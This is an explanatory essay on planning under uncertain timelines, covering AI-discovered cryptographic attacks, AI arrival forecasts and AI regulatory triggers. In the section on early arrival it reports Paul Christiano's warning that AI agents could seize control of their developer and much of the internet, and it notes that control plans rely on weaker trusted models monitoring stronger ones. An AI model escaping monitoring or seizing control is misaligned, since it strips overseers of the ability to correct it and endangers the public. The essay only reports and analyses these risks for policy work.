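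One of these was HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that the American standards institute, NIST, was considering as an additional standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a much better attack, which the company published in July 2026. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher who guided the model was not an expert in lattices.

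Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack it, and the model found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended security. That removed much of its appeal, and its designers withdrew it.

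No product had to change, since nobody had deployed HAWK. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, published on the website of the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) argues that the review process worked. That is true of HAWK, but less reassuring about algorithms already in use. Human reviewers had missed the flaw for two years, and NIST approved its main post-quantum standards before AI systems could do this kind of work. An earlier candidate, SIKE, also reached a late stage of review before researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop. The Hacker News (2026) describes a separate test in which five AI models each broke between six and 12 full-strength schemes.

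In July Anthropic stressed that the attack was specific to HAWK and did not affect lattice-based encryption in general. Around the start of December the company published results that weaken the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the lattice standards central to the American migration. The method does not break either standard in practice, but Otto reports that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run.

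The National Security Agency responded by urging faster migration. Britain's NCSC called for urgent action but kept its timetable, as Woollacott reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (2026). Financial regulators also kept their deadlines but asked banks and insurers to prepare contingency plans for weaknesses in encryption, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026).

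Moving quickly to the new algorithms still makes sense, even though they have just become less trustworthy, because a large quantum computer would break the old ones and nobody has a practical attack on the new ones. An organisation can also use both in a hybrid system, where two computers agree on one secret by the old method and another by the new, then combine them. An attacker then has to break both methods.

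Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a quantum computer arrives while a secret still matters, and a 10 per cent chance that someone finds a practical attack on the new algorithm. If these events are independent and nothing else can go wrong, the secret has a 50 per cent chance of exposure under the old method, 10 per cent under the new one and 5 per cent under the hybrid. The events may not be independent, since better AI could speed up both. Vought also calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap", and mistakes in a complicated system can create new weaknesses. For secrets that must last decades, the extra protection is probably worth the trouble.

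American and British officials also recommend cryptographic agility, the ability to swap algorithms with little disruption. This can mean naming the algorithm in a settings file instead of building it into the program. Agility is particularly useful for signatures, because agencies could switch to SLH-DSA, a standard that doesn't depend on lattices but is slower and has much larger signatures. Agility can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded. If someone breaks ML-KEM in 2040, they will be able to read recorded traffic from 2028 that relied on it alone, however quickly its owners switch algorithms. This is another reason to use hybrids for long-lived secrets.

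### Why early preparation suits encryption better

Nobody yet knows whether the migration to quantum-resistant encryption will look wise in 2050. A quantum computer that can break current encryption may never be built, or it may be built before agencies finish migrating. Even so, the case for preparing is stronger than it was for breeder reactors.

Separating plutonium was hard to undo, and Britain will need decades to put its stock into a form fit for burial. Changing encryption is easier to reverse, because an organisation can replace an algorithm or add a new one while keeping the old. Waiting to change it does permanent damage, however, because nobody can recall a message that a spy has copied.

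The two preparations also differ in their value if the technology never arrives. Without breeders, the plutonium became a cost and a security risk, whereas the mathematical attacks of 2026 have shown that better-organised encryption keeps some of its value even without quantum computers.

The two cases differ more clearly in how much warning planners could expect than in lead times. Breeder planners could also say that reactors and fuel plants took many years to build, but they would have seen a uranium shortage coming. In a 1983 editorial quoted by Cochran and colleagues, *Nuclear Engineering International* pointed out that uranium would not suddenly run out and that there would be "plenty of time to identify the trend". If the price of uranium had doubled from $130 a kilogram, electricity from a new ordinary reactor would have cost only about 5 per cent more. A foreign intelligence service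 that built a code-breaking quantum computer, by contrast, would have strong reasons to hide it, so the first clear sign could come after the harm.

Britain could have prepared for breeders at less risk by waiting until someone ordered a commercial breeder before separating plutonium to fuel them. Some British nuclear stations of the 1970s took more than eight years to build, which would have left time to produce at least part of the first load of fuel. If uranium had become scarce, waiting might have delayed the breeder fleet by a few years. Nobody placed an order, so waiting would have left Britain with much less plutonium to bury.

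## Which arrival dates should AI policy prepare for?

A government preparing for transformative AI in 2028 could test today's models and help the companies that build them improve their security. It might do better to fund doctoral students if it were preparing for 2045. Staff and money are limited, and a government can't work out how to divide them from forecasts alone if those forecasts are wide enough to include both years.

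Some people would prioritize early arrival, because the world is least ready for it. Toby Ord would spread preparation across the whole range of dates. Others think speculative dates should not drive policy at all, because institutions will determine how quickly AI changes society.

Predictions of when advanced AI will arrive span a narrower range than they once did. Before ChatGPT, people who wanted to start preparing argued that it might arrive in 10 or 20 years, and their opponents saw no evidence that it would arrive within 30. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that industry leaders and traditional sceptics now mostly expect human-level AI in three to twenty years. Toner concludes that work on safeguards should begin immediately.

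Some forecasts have moved less. The average forecast in the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. But even an official who expects to wait twenty years can no longer dismiss work as premature because it takes ten years to produce results.

### The case for putting early arrival first

Sarma and colleagues set out an argument that preparing too late for transformative AI could do far more harm than preparing too soon. If it arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, developers may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards while governments improvise rules. If it arrives in 2050, a country that started preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring, but it can use them in the meantime.

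If the technology arrived early, fewer people would be working on the problem, so each of them could make more difference. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued more generally in 2015 that if extra work on a risk brings diminishing returns, and more people will join later, people today should favour risks that might come early, because future researchers can help with a danger that arrives in 2045 but will be too late for one that arrives in 2028.

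Early arrival may also be more dangerous. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) explains that if AI is easy to improve, it will arrive sooner and advance faster afterwards. Many plans for controlling powerful AI use weaker, trusted systems to monitor stronger ones, and these plans work less well if each new system is far more capable than the last.

Some researchers think there may be very little time to prepare. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, reports Paul Christiano's warning that AI agents could take control of the company that built them, and then of much of the internet, within 6 to 12 months. Christiano stresses that this timing is highly uncertain. He also thinks the leading companies' security is so poor that a foreign government could steal their models. AI development would then be hard to stop, even after a company discovered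 that its systems were dangerous. If he is right, governments should begin with measures that can work within months, such as better security at those companies.

### Weighting dates by influence

People who disagree about dates can still use the same rule. They weight each period by the chance that AI arrives in it, multiplied by the difference that work can make if it does. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of arrival within five years, and that a year of work would make three times as much difference in that case as in the case of a later arrival:

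early: 0.2 × 3 = 0.6

late: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

Late arrival still has more weight, but not by much. Early arrival would have more if work made over four times as much difference in the early case, or if the multiplier stayed at three and the chance of early arrival rose above 25 per cent.

The next table gives early arrival's share of the total weight for other estimates.

| Chance of early arrival | Equal influence | Three times the influence | Five times the influence |
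|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 36% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 83% |

These shares can also guide how to divide a budget. Each extra person working on a period adds less than the one before, so the period with more weight shouldn't get everything. If every doubling of effort brings the same benefit, the best split matches the shares in the table. In the example, 43 per cent of the effort should go to preparing for early arrival, which is more than twice the probability of early arrival.

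### Ord's case for the whole range

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), Ord recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more to prepare for early arrival. He expects many ministers to hear that the date is uncertain and then assume whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

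Ord has the opposite worry about people who already work on AI risk. They may now be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, which would lead them to neglect work that takes a long time to produce results, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners. This is a favourable example, though, since fields that never grew tend to be forgotten.

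Ord's calculation concerns a book, which takes about five years from first planning to readers acting on it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Even if the book would be worthless in that case, its expected value is still 80 per cent of what it would be if AI were certain not to arrive first. An author should therefore choose the book over a quicker project that is useful whenever AI arrives, as long as the book would be more than 1.25 times as valuable as that project if it came out in time.

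The 80 per cent figure assumes that work matters equally in both cases. If work matters three times as much when arrival is early, the late book keeps only 0.8 of a total weight of 1.4, or 57 per cent of its value. It would then have to be 1.75 times as valuable as the quick project to match it. Ord accepts that the greater influence of work done now can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He still guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, because that option is often several times better than the next best.

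Late arrival also changes which plans make sense. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field, and nobody knows who will run the American government. American limits on chip exports may have backfired by then, since China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry. Ord is therefore less keen on plans tailored to the people and companies that are powerful today.

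### The reply to Ord

In a published reply, one reader agrees that the range of dates is broad but argues that most people should focus on early arrival anyway. They give a 25 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. If early and late arrival are equally likely, early arrival deserves more weight if work would make even slightly more difference in that case. Ord's one-in-five estimate is for AI that transforms the world, which could come some time after automated research, so the two forecasts may be closer than they look.

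The reader also thinks that work has more influence if arrival is early, because people can plan more precisely for a world that resembles today's and tend to think more practically about an event that is close. Finally, the reader expects work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI arrives late, more so than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI arrives early.

That last point could decide which project is better. In the worked example, a project designed for late arrival scores 0.8 if it is useless when AI comes early. A project designed for early arrival scores 0.6, plus whatever it is still worth if AI comes late. If it is then a quarter as useful as the late project, it gains 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and the two scores are equal. If it is more than a quarter as useful, it scores higher, even though early arrival is less likely.

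Many measures should pass this test easily. A government that trains people to evaluate AI models in 2027 will still be able to use most of their skills in 2035, though it will have to update the evaluations. An emergency plan written around today's three leading companies might not pass, because other companies could be in the lead by then.

Slow research may also have some value if transformative AI arrives early. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can hand unfinished research to AI systems once those systems can continue it. Even an incomplete plan would let humans influence which questions the AI works on. But the research would help only if developers had time to use the results and good reason to trust them.

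### Different dates for researchers and funders

The best date to prepare for also depends on who is preparing. Forethought compared three cases, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For preventing an AI takeover, it recommends that experienced researchers and policymakers focus on the 2027 case if they can start immediately. It recommends that funders focus on a date closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027.

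Other work, such as efforts to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, matters only if people stay in control of AI. Forethought expects human control to be more likely if AI arrives late, so it tentatively advises people doing this work to focus on arrival dates around 2045.

The value of reducing the risk of takeover is the size of the reduction multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. Two researchers estimated the value of that future by multiplying rough probabilities that humanity would avoid other disasters, such as extreme concentration of power or a great-power war. One researcher's estimate was 29 per cent higher if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, and the other's was 54 per cent higher. If the two dates were equally likely, a person would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2027 case as in the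 2035 case to justify focusing on 2027.

The researchers admit that their percentages could easily have put 2027 ahead if they had made the estimates on a different day, so an official should not set a budget by them. But the advice to researchers and funders also rests on the simpler fact that an expert can change projects next week, while a large grant programme takes years to build.

### Should speculative dates drive policy at all?

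Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the timing of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may soon discover drugs much faster, for example, but patients will still have to wait years for clinical trials. Governments can look for ways to speed up trials without knowing when AGI will arrive.

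Their position grew out of an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The essay also counts electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm, and they consider this the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For example, a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer no matter when AGI arrives.

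Kapoor and colleagues support their view with tests in which AI agents tried to do open-ended research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such work and tasks where success is easy to verify. This year's mathematical breakthroughs are consistent with this view, because a computer can check a proof. The test results apply only to the systems tested, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. The gap is less reassuring about security, since an attacker can easily verify whether an AI has broken into a computer.

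Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are not worried about catastrophe expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. To make the disagreement precise, Cotra suggests supposing that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asking how many years of progress, at the old pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. One can expect institutions to have time to adapt if the answer is two, but not if it is fifty.

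Rules that come too soon also do harm. They burden small firms, and Sarma and colleagues warn that strict rules could block open-source development and leave a few large companies with more power. Rules could also restrict the AI tools that people use to defend computer networks. Officials tend to give these harms too little weight because they are spread out and slow to appear, and nobody can count the inventions a rule prevented. A disaster after a failure to prepare, by contrast, would be obvious to everyone.

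This is a good answer to the argument from asymmetric costs when the measure is a broad restriction on developers. It is much weaker when the measure is hiring people to test AI systems, which restricts nobody. Sarma and colleagues themselves want security policy to assume the earlier plausible dates, while support for research and training continues steadily regardless of the forecasts. Even someone who doubts every early forecast could accept that division, because an unnecessary testing team costs little.

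### The danger of a long wait

A late arrival could still be dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments cannot tell how close their rivals are. A government that cannot distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones will assume the worst, and may decide to strike before its rival gets stronger. Kreps compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

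AI makes the problem harder because governments can count missiles but cannot easily see progress hidden in private code and data. Kreps therefore thinks fast, visible development could be safer than slow, secret development. Once AGI arrives, it might also help by predicting how a rival would interpret a threat or a blockade.

Miles Brundage disagrees in the same collection, arguing that speed makes companies cut corners on safety. Companies had sometimes held back a new model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had only days or weeks to test one. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

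Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can observe signs of progress, such as training scale and test results. If AGI is only a few years away, hurrying avoids much less uncertainty. Hurrying also doesn't make countries more open about their progress. Kreps concedes that a country that reveals its progress could fall behind one that hides it, and a close race makes hiding more tempting.

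The case for reducing uncertainty is stronger than the case for speed. Kreps and colleagues mention tracking computing power, auditing hardware and watching energy use as ways to check what a rival is doing without intrusive inspections. Such monitoring is one preparation for early arrival that becomes more valuable if AGI arrives late, because governments will need it for longer.

### Warnings and false alarms

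Preparation for late arrival can wait if there will be a clear warning. Ord does not expect one, and thinks the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI arrives. But a late arrival may well give more warning than an early one. Forethought expects AI to improve more slowly if it arrives late, which would give institutions more time to notice problems and respond. A government could then postpone some of its preparations for arrival in 2045, which is another reason to put early arrival first today. But it could not postpone the slowest work, because a student who starts a doctorate when the warning comes may finish too late.

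False alarms are the main danger of concentrating on early dates. Ord expects that if 2027 passes quietly, many people will dismiss those who mentioned that year, although the scenario *AI 2027* was meant as an illustration. Valentine, a critic of the focus on doom, suggests in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) that people reconsider that focus if 2028 feels basically the same as mid-2025. Valentine admits that this condition is imprecise, and it already looks unlikely to be met because AI can now complete much longer tasks.

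So far, near-term forecasts of AI's abilities have not been false alarms. Todd reckons that anyone who took company leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted progress well. We can infer little from that record about forecasts of catastrophe, which are much harder to test.

The worked example can also include lost credibility. Suppose a public campaign about early arrival is worth 0.6, but the campaigners lose a quarter of their later influence if AI does not arrive early. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which leaves 0.4. If they lost three-quarters of their influence, the campaign would be worthless. They can reduce the damage by stating a probability instead of a year. If they say there is a one in five chance of arrival within five years, and AI does not arrive in that time, they have not been proved wrong, though some listeners will think they have.

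### Will later generations be better placed?

If AI arrives late, the people who deal with it will probably have more money and know more about the systems they face. They might also be able to employ AI researchers in large numbers. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which has done much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by two to six.

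Safety researchers may also have less influence if AI arrives late. Many now work at or with the leading AI companies, and might find it harder to reach decision-makers if a government ran the leading project. Forethought thinks that by 2045 that government could easily be China's, so it sees more value in helping a Chinese safety community develop if AI arrives late. Such a community takes years to build, so someone would have to start long before anyone knew whether it would be needed.

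Ord considered in 2014 which work on a danger to do early and which to leave until the danger is close. People working long beforehand cannot see the danger clearly, so they are likely to waste effort on its details. But they are better placed than anyone later to set a field's direction and help it grow. A government could apply this to AI by training specialists now and leaving the detailed rules for the systems of 2045 to people who can examine those systems.

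## Should AI rules follow dates or observed events?

Legislators who want to regulate advanced AI have to decide when each duty begins. They can name a date or tie the duty to something observable, such as the size of a model or what it can do. They can also create an agency and let its officials decide later.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Xavier (2026) explains in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that a government that acts too early may entrench weak or badly aimed rules, while one that waits for fuller evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Collingridge worried that a technology becomes hard to change once it is established, and the evidence dilemma adds the same concern about bad rules.

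| What starts the duty | What lawmakers must know in advance | If AI comes early | If AI comes late | If AI comes unevenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | When firms and regulators will be ready | The duty is not yet in force | Firms obey rules written for older systems | One date is too late for some uses and too soon for others |
| The size of a model or company | How size relates to danger | A dangerous model may fall below the limit | The limit catches ordinary models | Small specialised models escape |
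| A demonstrated capability | Which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them | Harm may follow the test too quickly | Little is lost, but tests go stale | Abilities without a test slip through |
| An official's decision | Which skills and powers the agency will need | The agency is still hiring | Budgets and attention fade | Officials may be watching the wrong field |

### Calendar deadlines

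The European Union's AI Act relies on dates. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and it became law in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days before that date moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

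The technical standards for compliance were not ready. The Commission had first suggested starting the duties once the standards were available, and no later than the two new dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for firms to plan around. But firms that prepared for August 2026 spent money that slower rivals saved, so some may now wait to see whether the next deadline moves too.

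A deadline works best when the problem already exists and lawmakers know how long preparation takes. Hiring software can discriminate today, so the high-risk duties are useful no matter when transformative AI arrives. The encryption deadlines similarly depend heavily on how long the switch will take. Deadlines work poorly for systems nobody has built yet. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by its use and had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

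### Size thresholds

California, New York and Illinois regulate AI developers by size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

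New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours for such a report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, making Illinois the first state to require them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these laws needs a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. A developer can also estimate the size of a training run before it starts, so a size threshold gives more warning than a test of the finished model. But lawmakers have to assume a relation between size and danger, and that relation changes. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, and a model needs 10²⁶ operations today, a model with the same ability would need a ninth as many in two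 years, far below California's limit.

Xavier reports that many recent gains, especially in mathematics and software, came from training after the main run and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A limit on training operations does not cover the computation models use when they answer.

Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, writes in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that the computing thresholds in an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, were out of date before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations, but it requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year. That is a sensible fix, although the legislature still has to pass each change.

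Startups dispute whether the revenue test spares them the burden of compliance, according to an article in Lawfare. The test would also miss a small company with a dangerous model.

A mistake in a threshold would matter more if no state could correct it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan from one leading developer to write the three state laws into federal law and then bar states from passing their own. Companies would have one set of rules, but only Congress could update a threshold that had stopped working.

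### Capability triggers

A rule can also take effect when a model shows a dangerous ability. Holden Karnofsky described such rules as "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a specified ability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay deployment or further development until they are ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer might need security strong enough to stop a criminal group from stealing the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks built on this idea.

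A capability trigger requires safeguards only once a model gains a dangerous ability, so it costs developers little if AI improves slowly. It also suits uneven progress, since a model can reach the trigger for hacking years before the one for biology. But someone has to identify the dangerous abilities in advance and design tests that detect them, and testers may miss an ability if they don't know how to draw it out of the model.

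Voluntary commitments are also weak because the developer can rewrite them. In 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its safety policy with version 3.0. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi says the new version's main design principle is flexibility, and argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Flexibility can be justified because thresholds that seemed sensible in 2023 may not suit the systems of 2026. But safeguards become expensive when the trigger is met, and a company can then find good reasons to revise its policy. A legislature can also revise its rules, but it has to do so in public.

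Xavier proposes that public bodies set automatic triggers. If certain abilities or patterns of misuse appeared, access controls would tighten, an independent review would start or the system would be suspended. The arrangement would be reviewed every three or six months. Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested this framework, and the *International AI Safety Report* found little evidence about how well companies' existing frameworks work in practice.

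### Standing capacity

The legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to "prepare to regulate" before deciding what the regulations should be. They assume that transformative AI could arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that building a competent agency takes a long time. Their measures include:

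- reporting requirements and legal protection for whistleblowers
- government teams that can test models before release
- channels for sharing information with allied countries
- definitions that officials can update faster than a statute
- voluntary standards for protecting models from theft

Winter and Bullock say that these measures would place a negligible burden on AI companies and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. That seems plausible for testing teams and whistleblower protection, but less obvious for mandatory tests before release, which they also mention, because a developer might have to hold back a finished product while officials examine it.

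Ball takes a similar position for a different reason. Ball guesses that transformative AI will first appear between 2029 and 2035, but thinks a belief that uncertain is a poor basis for rules that impose real costs, since early rules lock in their writers' assumptions. The AI Action Plan was therefore meant to contain measures that make sense whatever happens. Some critics called it a "no regrets" document that avoided hard choices, and Ball replied that this was the right approach for now.

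The same phrase came up repeatedly at a meeting of about 80 officials and experts at the US Capitol in September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists the options from the meeting, including independent evaluation, war games about loss of control, and a coordination centre partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center. Participants broadly agreed on this kind of preparation, even though they disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive.

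One objection is that the time for preparation alone has passed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on AI Exponential* in June 2026 that advocates of AI safety had mostly asked for measures that preserve options, such as transparency laws and data on jobs. He calls these "not enough". He argues that the risks have now appeared, so governments should require technical tests of leading models, as aviation authorities do for aircraft.

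A reader of Ball's essay objects that waiting may clarify which policies are wise but could also make them harder to pass if AI politics becomes coarser and more populist, as Ball expects. An agency with staff but no legal powers would then know what to do but lack the authority to act. This is a good reason to give it some powers from the start, such as the right to demand information and to order an emergency halt under conditions that a court can review.

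### How an adaptive plan works

London will eventually need better protection against tidal floods, but nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, therefore sets out a sequence of measures whose timing can change. Planners who use this method, known as adaptive planning, go through roughly five steps:

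1. They find the threshold at which the existing defences stop being good enough, such as a certain rise in sea level.
2. They list the measures that could follow, such as higher river walls or a new barrier, and check which ones would rule out others.
3. They estimate each measure's lead time, including design, funding and construction.
4. They work back from the threshold to a decision point, the last moment at which they can start and still finish in time.
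5. They monitor signals that show how fast the threshold is approaching, and move the decision point when the signals change.

The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the whole plan every ten years. The latest review moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. Officials have until about 2040 to decide how to replace or improve the barrier, and the new or improved barrier has to be ready by 2070.

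Suppose a barrier copes until the sea has risen by 60 centimetres, and a replacement takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, work must start when the rise reaches 30 centimetres. If it rises by 2 centimetres a year, work must start immediately. In general:

decision point = threshold − (yearly change × lead time in years)

A planner who watches only the level of the sea, and not its speed, will therefore start too late if the rise accelerates.

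The method transfers to AI only in part. Tide gauges are cheap, and nobody who reads them profits from a low figure, whereas the signals for AI are mostly inside private companies. The sea also takes decades to rise by an amount that matters, so officials have several chances to notice a mistake. But the decision point is calculated the same way for AI, and the calculation shows whether a proposed trigger would leave enough time to act.

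### RAND's signals for different policies

Sarma and colleagues match each kind of policy to the evidence that should prompt it.

Security policy should follow demonstrated capability, so evaluators need access to models before release. If a model can help design a dangerous pathogen, evaluators also have to judge whether practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of laboratory work, would stop someone from making it.

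Governments should support innovation without waiting for a signal. Research programmes and computing centres take years to build, and a government that starts and stops them with each new forecast wastes money and loses people to competitors with steadier programmes.

Labour policy can follow observed effects, such as job losses and wage changes, if governments have already built retraining and benefit systems and left room in the budget to expand them.

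The scheme is useful because ministries can act without first agreeing on a definition of AGI. Its weakest part is the advice on labour, which assumes that disruption will take years. Sarma and colleagues concede that AI could quickly automate a broad range of office work without comparable new jobs appearing. Retraining would then fail no matter how early the government organised it, and only direct income support could help in time.

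The categories also overlap. A model that automates software engineering raises security concerns, changes what a government should invest in and threatens jobs. If the security services were already reacting to such a model, a finance ministry that waited for unemployment figures would be ignoring useful information.

### Testing the 50 per cent trigger

Sarma and colleagues want triggers to be concrete. For example, they say planners should revise any assumption of late arrival once AI systems have substantially automated more than 50 per cent of AI research.

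They also warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations, scored near the maximum on tests designed to stay difficult for years, and gained users at record speed, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute their meaning when they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. A trigger should therefore start a review and leave the response open.

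Even a review needs a clearer trigger than the American nuclear regulator's wait for fusion to become "more predictable". Ball set a better one, opposing SB 1047 but publicly promising to reconsider if models learned to reflect and catch their own mistakes. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, Ball tested it for a few weeks, decided that the condition was met, and a year later supported SB 53. The promise worked because it named the evidence beforehand, and it required only one person to change position.

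Anthropic's own figures show how quickly AI could reach the 50 per cent trigger. The company estimates that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the measured work, but it did none of it with complete autonomy.

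Whether the trigger has already been met therefore depends on what "substantially automated" means. In August, Anthropic was about halfway to the threshold if the AI has to lead the work, but had already passed it if collaboration is enough. Officials who adopt this trigger should settle the definition before the next figure comes out, because afterwards everyone will know which answer each definition gives.

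Two figures allow only a rough projection of the time available. A straight line from 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August reaches 50 per cent around February 2027. An S-shaped curve, which is more usual for a share that starts near zero and cannot exceed 100 per cent, reaches 50 per cent in October 2026.

On the straight line, the share rises by about 4 percentage points a month. If a government needs a year to respond and wants to finish before the share reaches 50 per cent, the formula from the flood plan puts the decision point at 50 − 50 = 0 per cent. Officials would have had to start in about February 2026, two months before Sarma and colleagues published the trigger. If they start when the share reaches 50 per cent, AI could be leading nearly all the work before they finish. The last tasks may be much harder to automate, which would leave more time. Still, the 50 per cent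 trigger suits only responses that take weeks or a few months, and slower measures need an earlier trigger.

### Who takes the measurements?

The 26 per cent estimate came largely from Claude. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. This is a practical way to examine so many tasks, but errors the two models share would not cancel out. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations check such figures.

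Outside checks have already proved useful. METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in a risk report Anthropic wrote that February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and its framing of the questions.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, interviewed roughly 15 employees, and estimated that progress had about doubled. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test results are analysed, and is 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A trigger set at "twice the normal pace" would go off under only some of these analyses.

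Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but the redactions mean a legislator has to trust METR's judgement without seeing what it was based on. A public agency with secure access could at least compare the evidence from several companies.

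*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It also warns that better data still may not reveal an extreme acceleration in advance, or rule one out. Sarma and colleagues explain that companies are unlikely to fix the patchy reporting alone, because a company that publishes alarming figures invites regulation and may help its rivals, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A legal duty to report in a common format would remove that disadvantage.

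*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on "loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after its main training run. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

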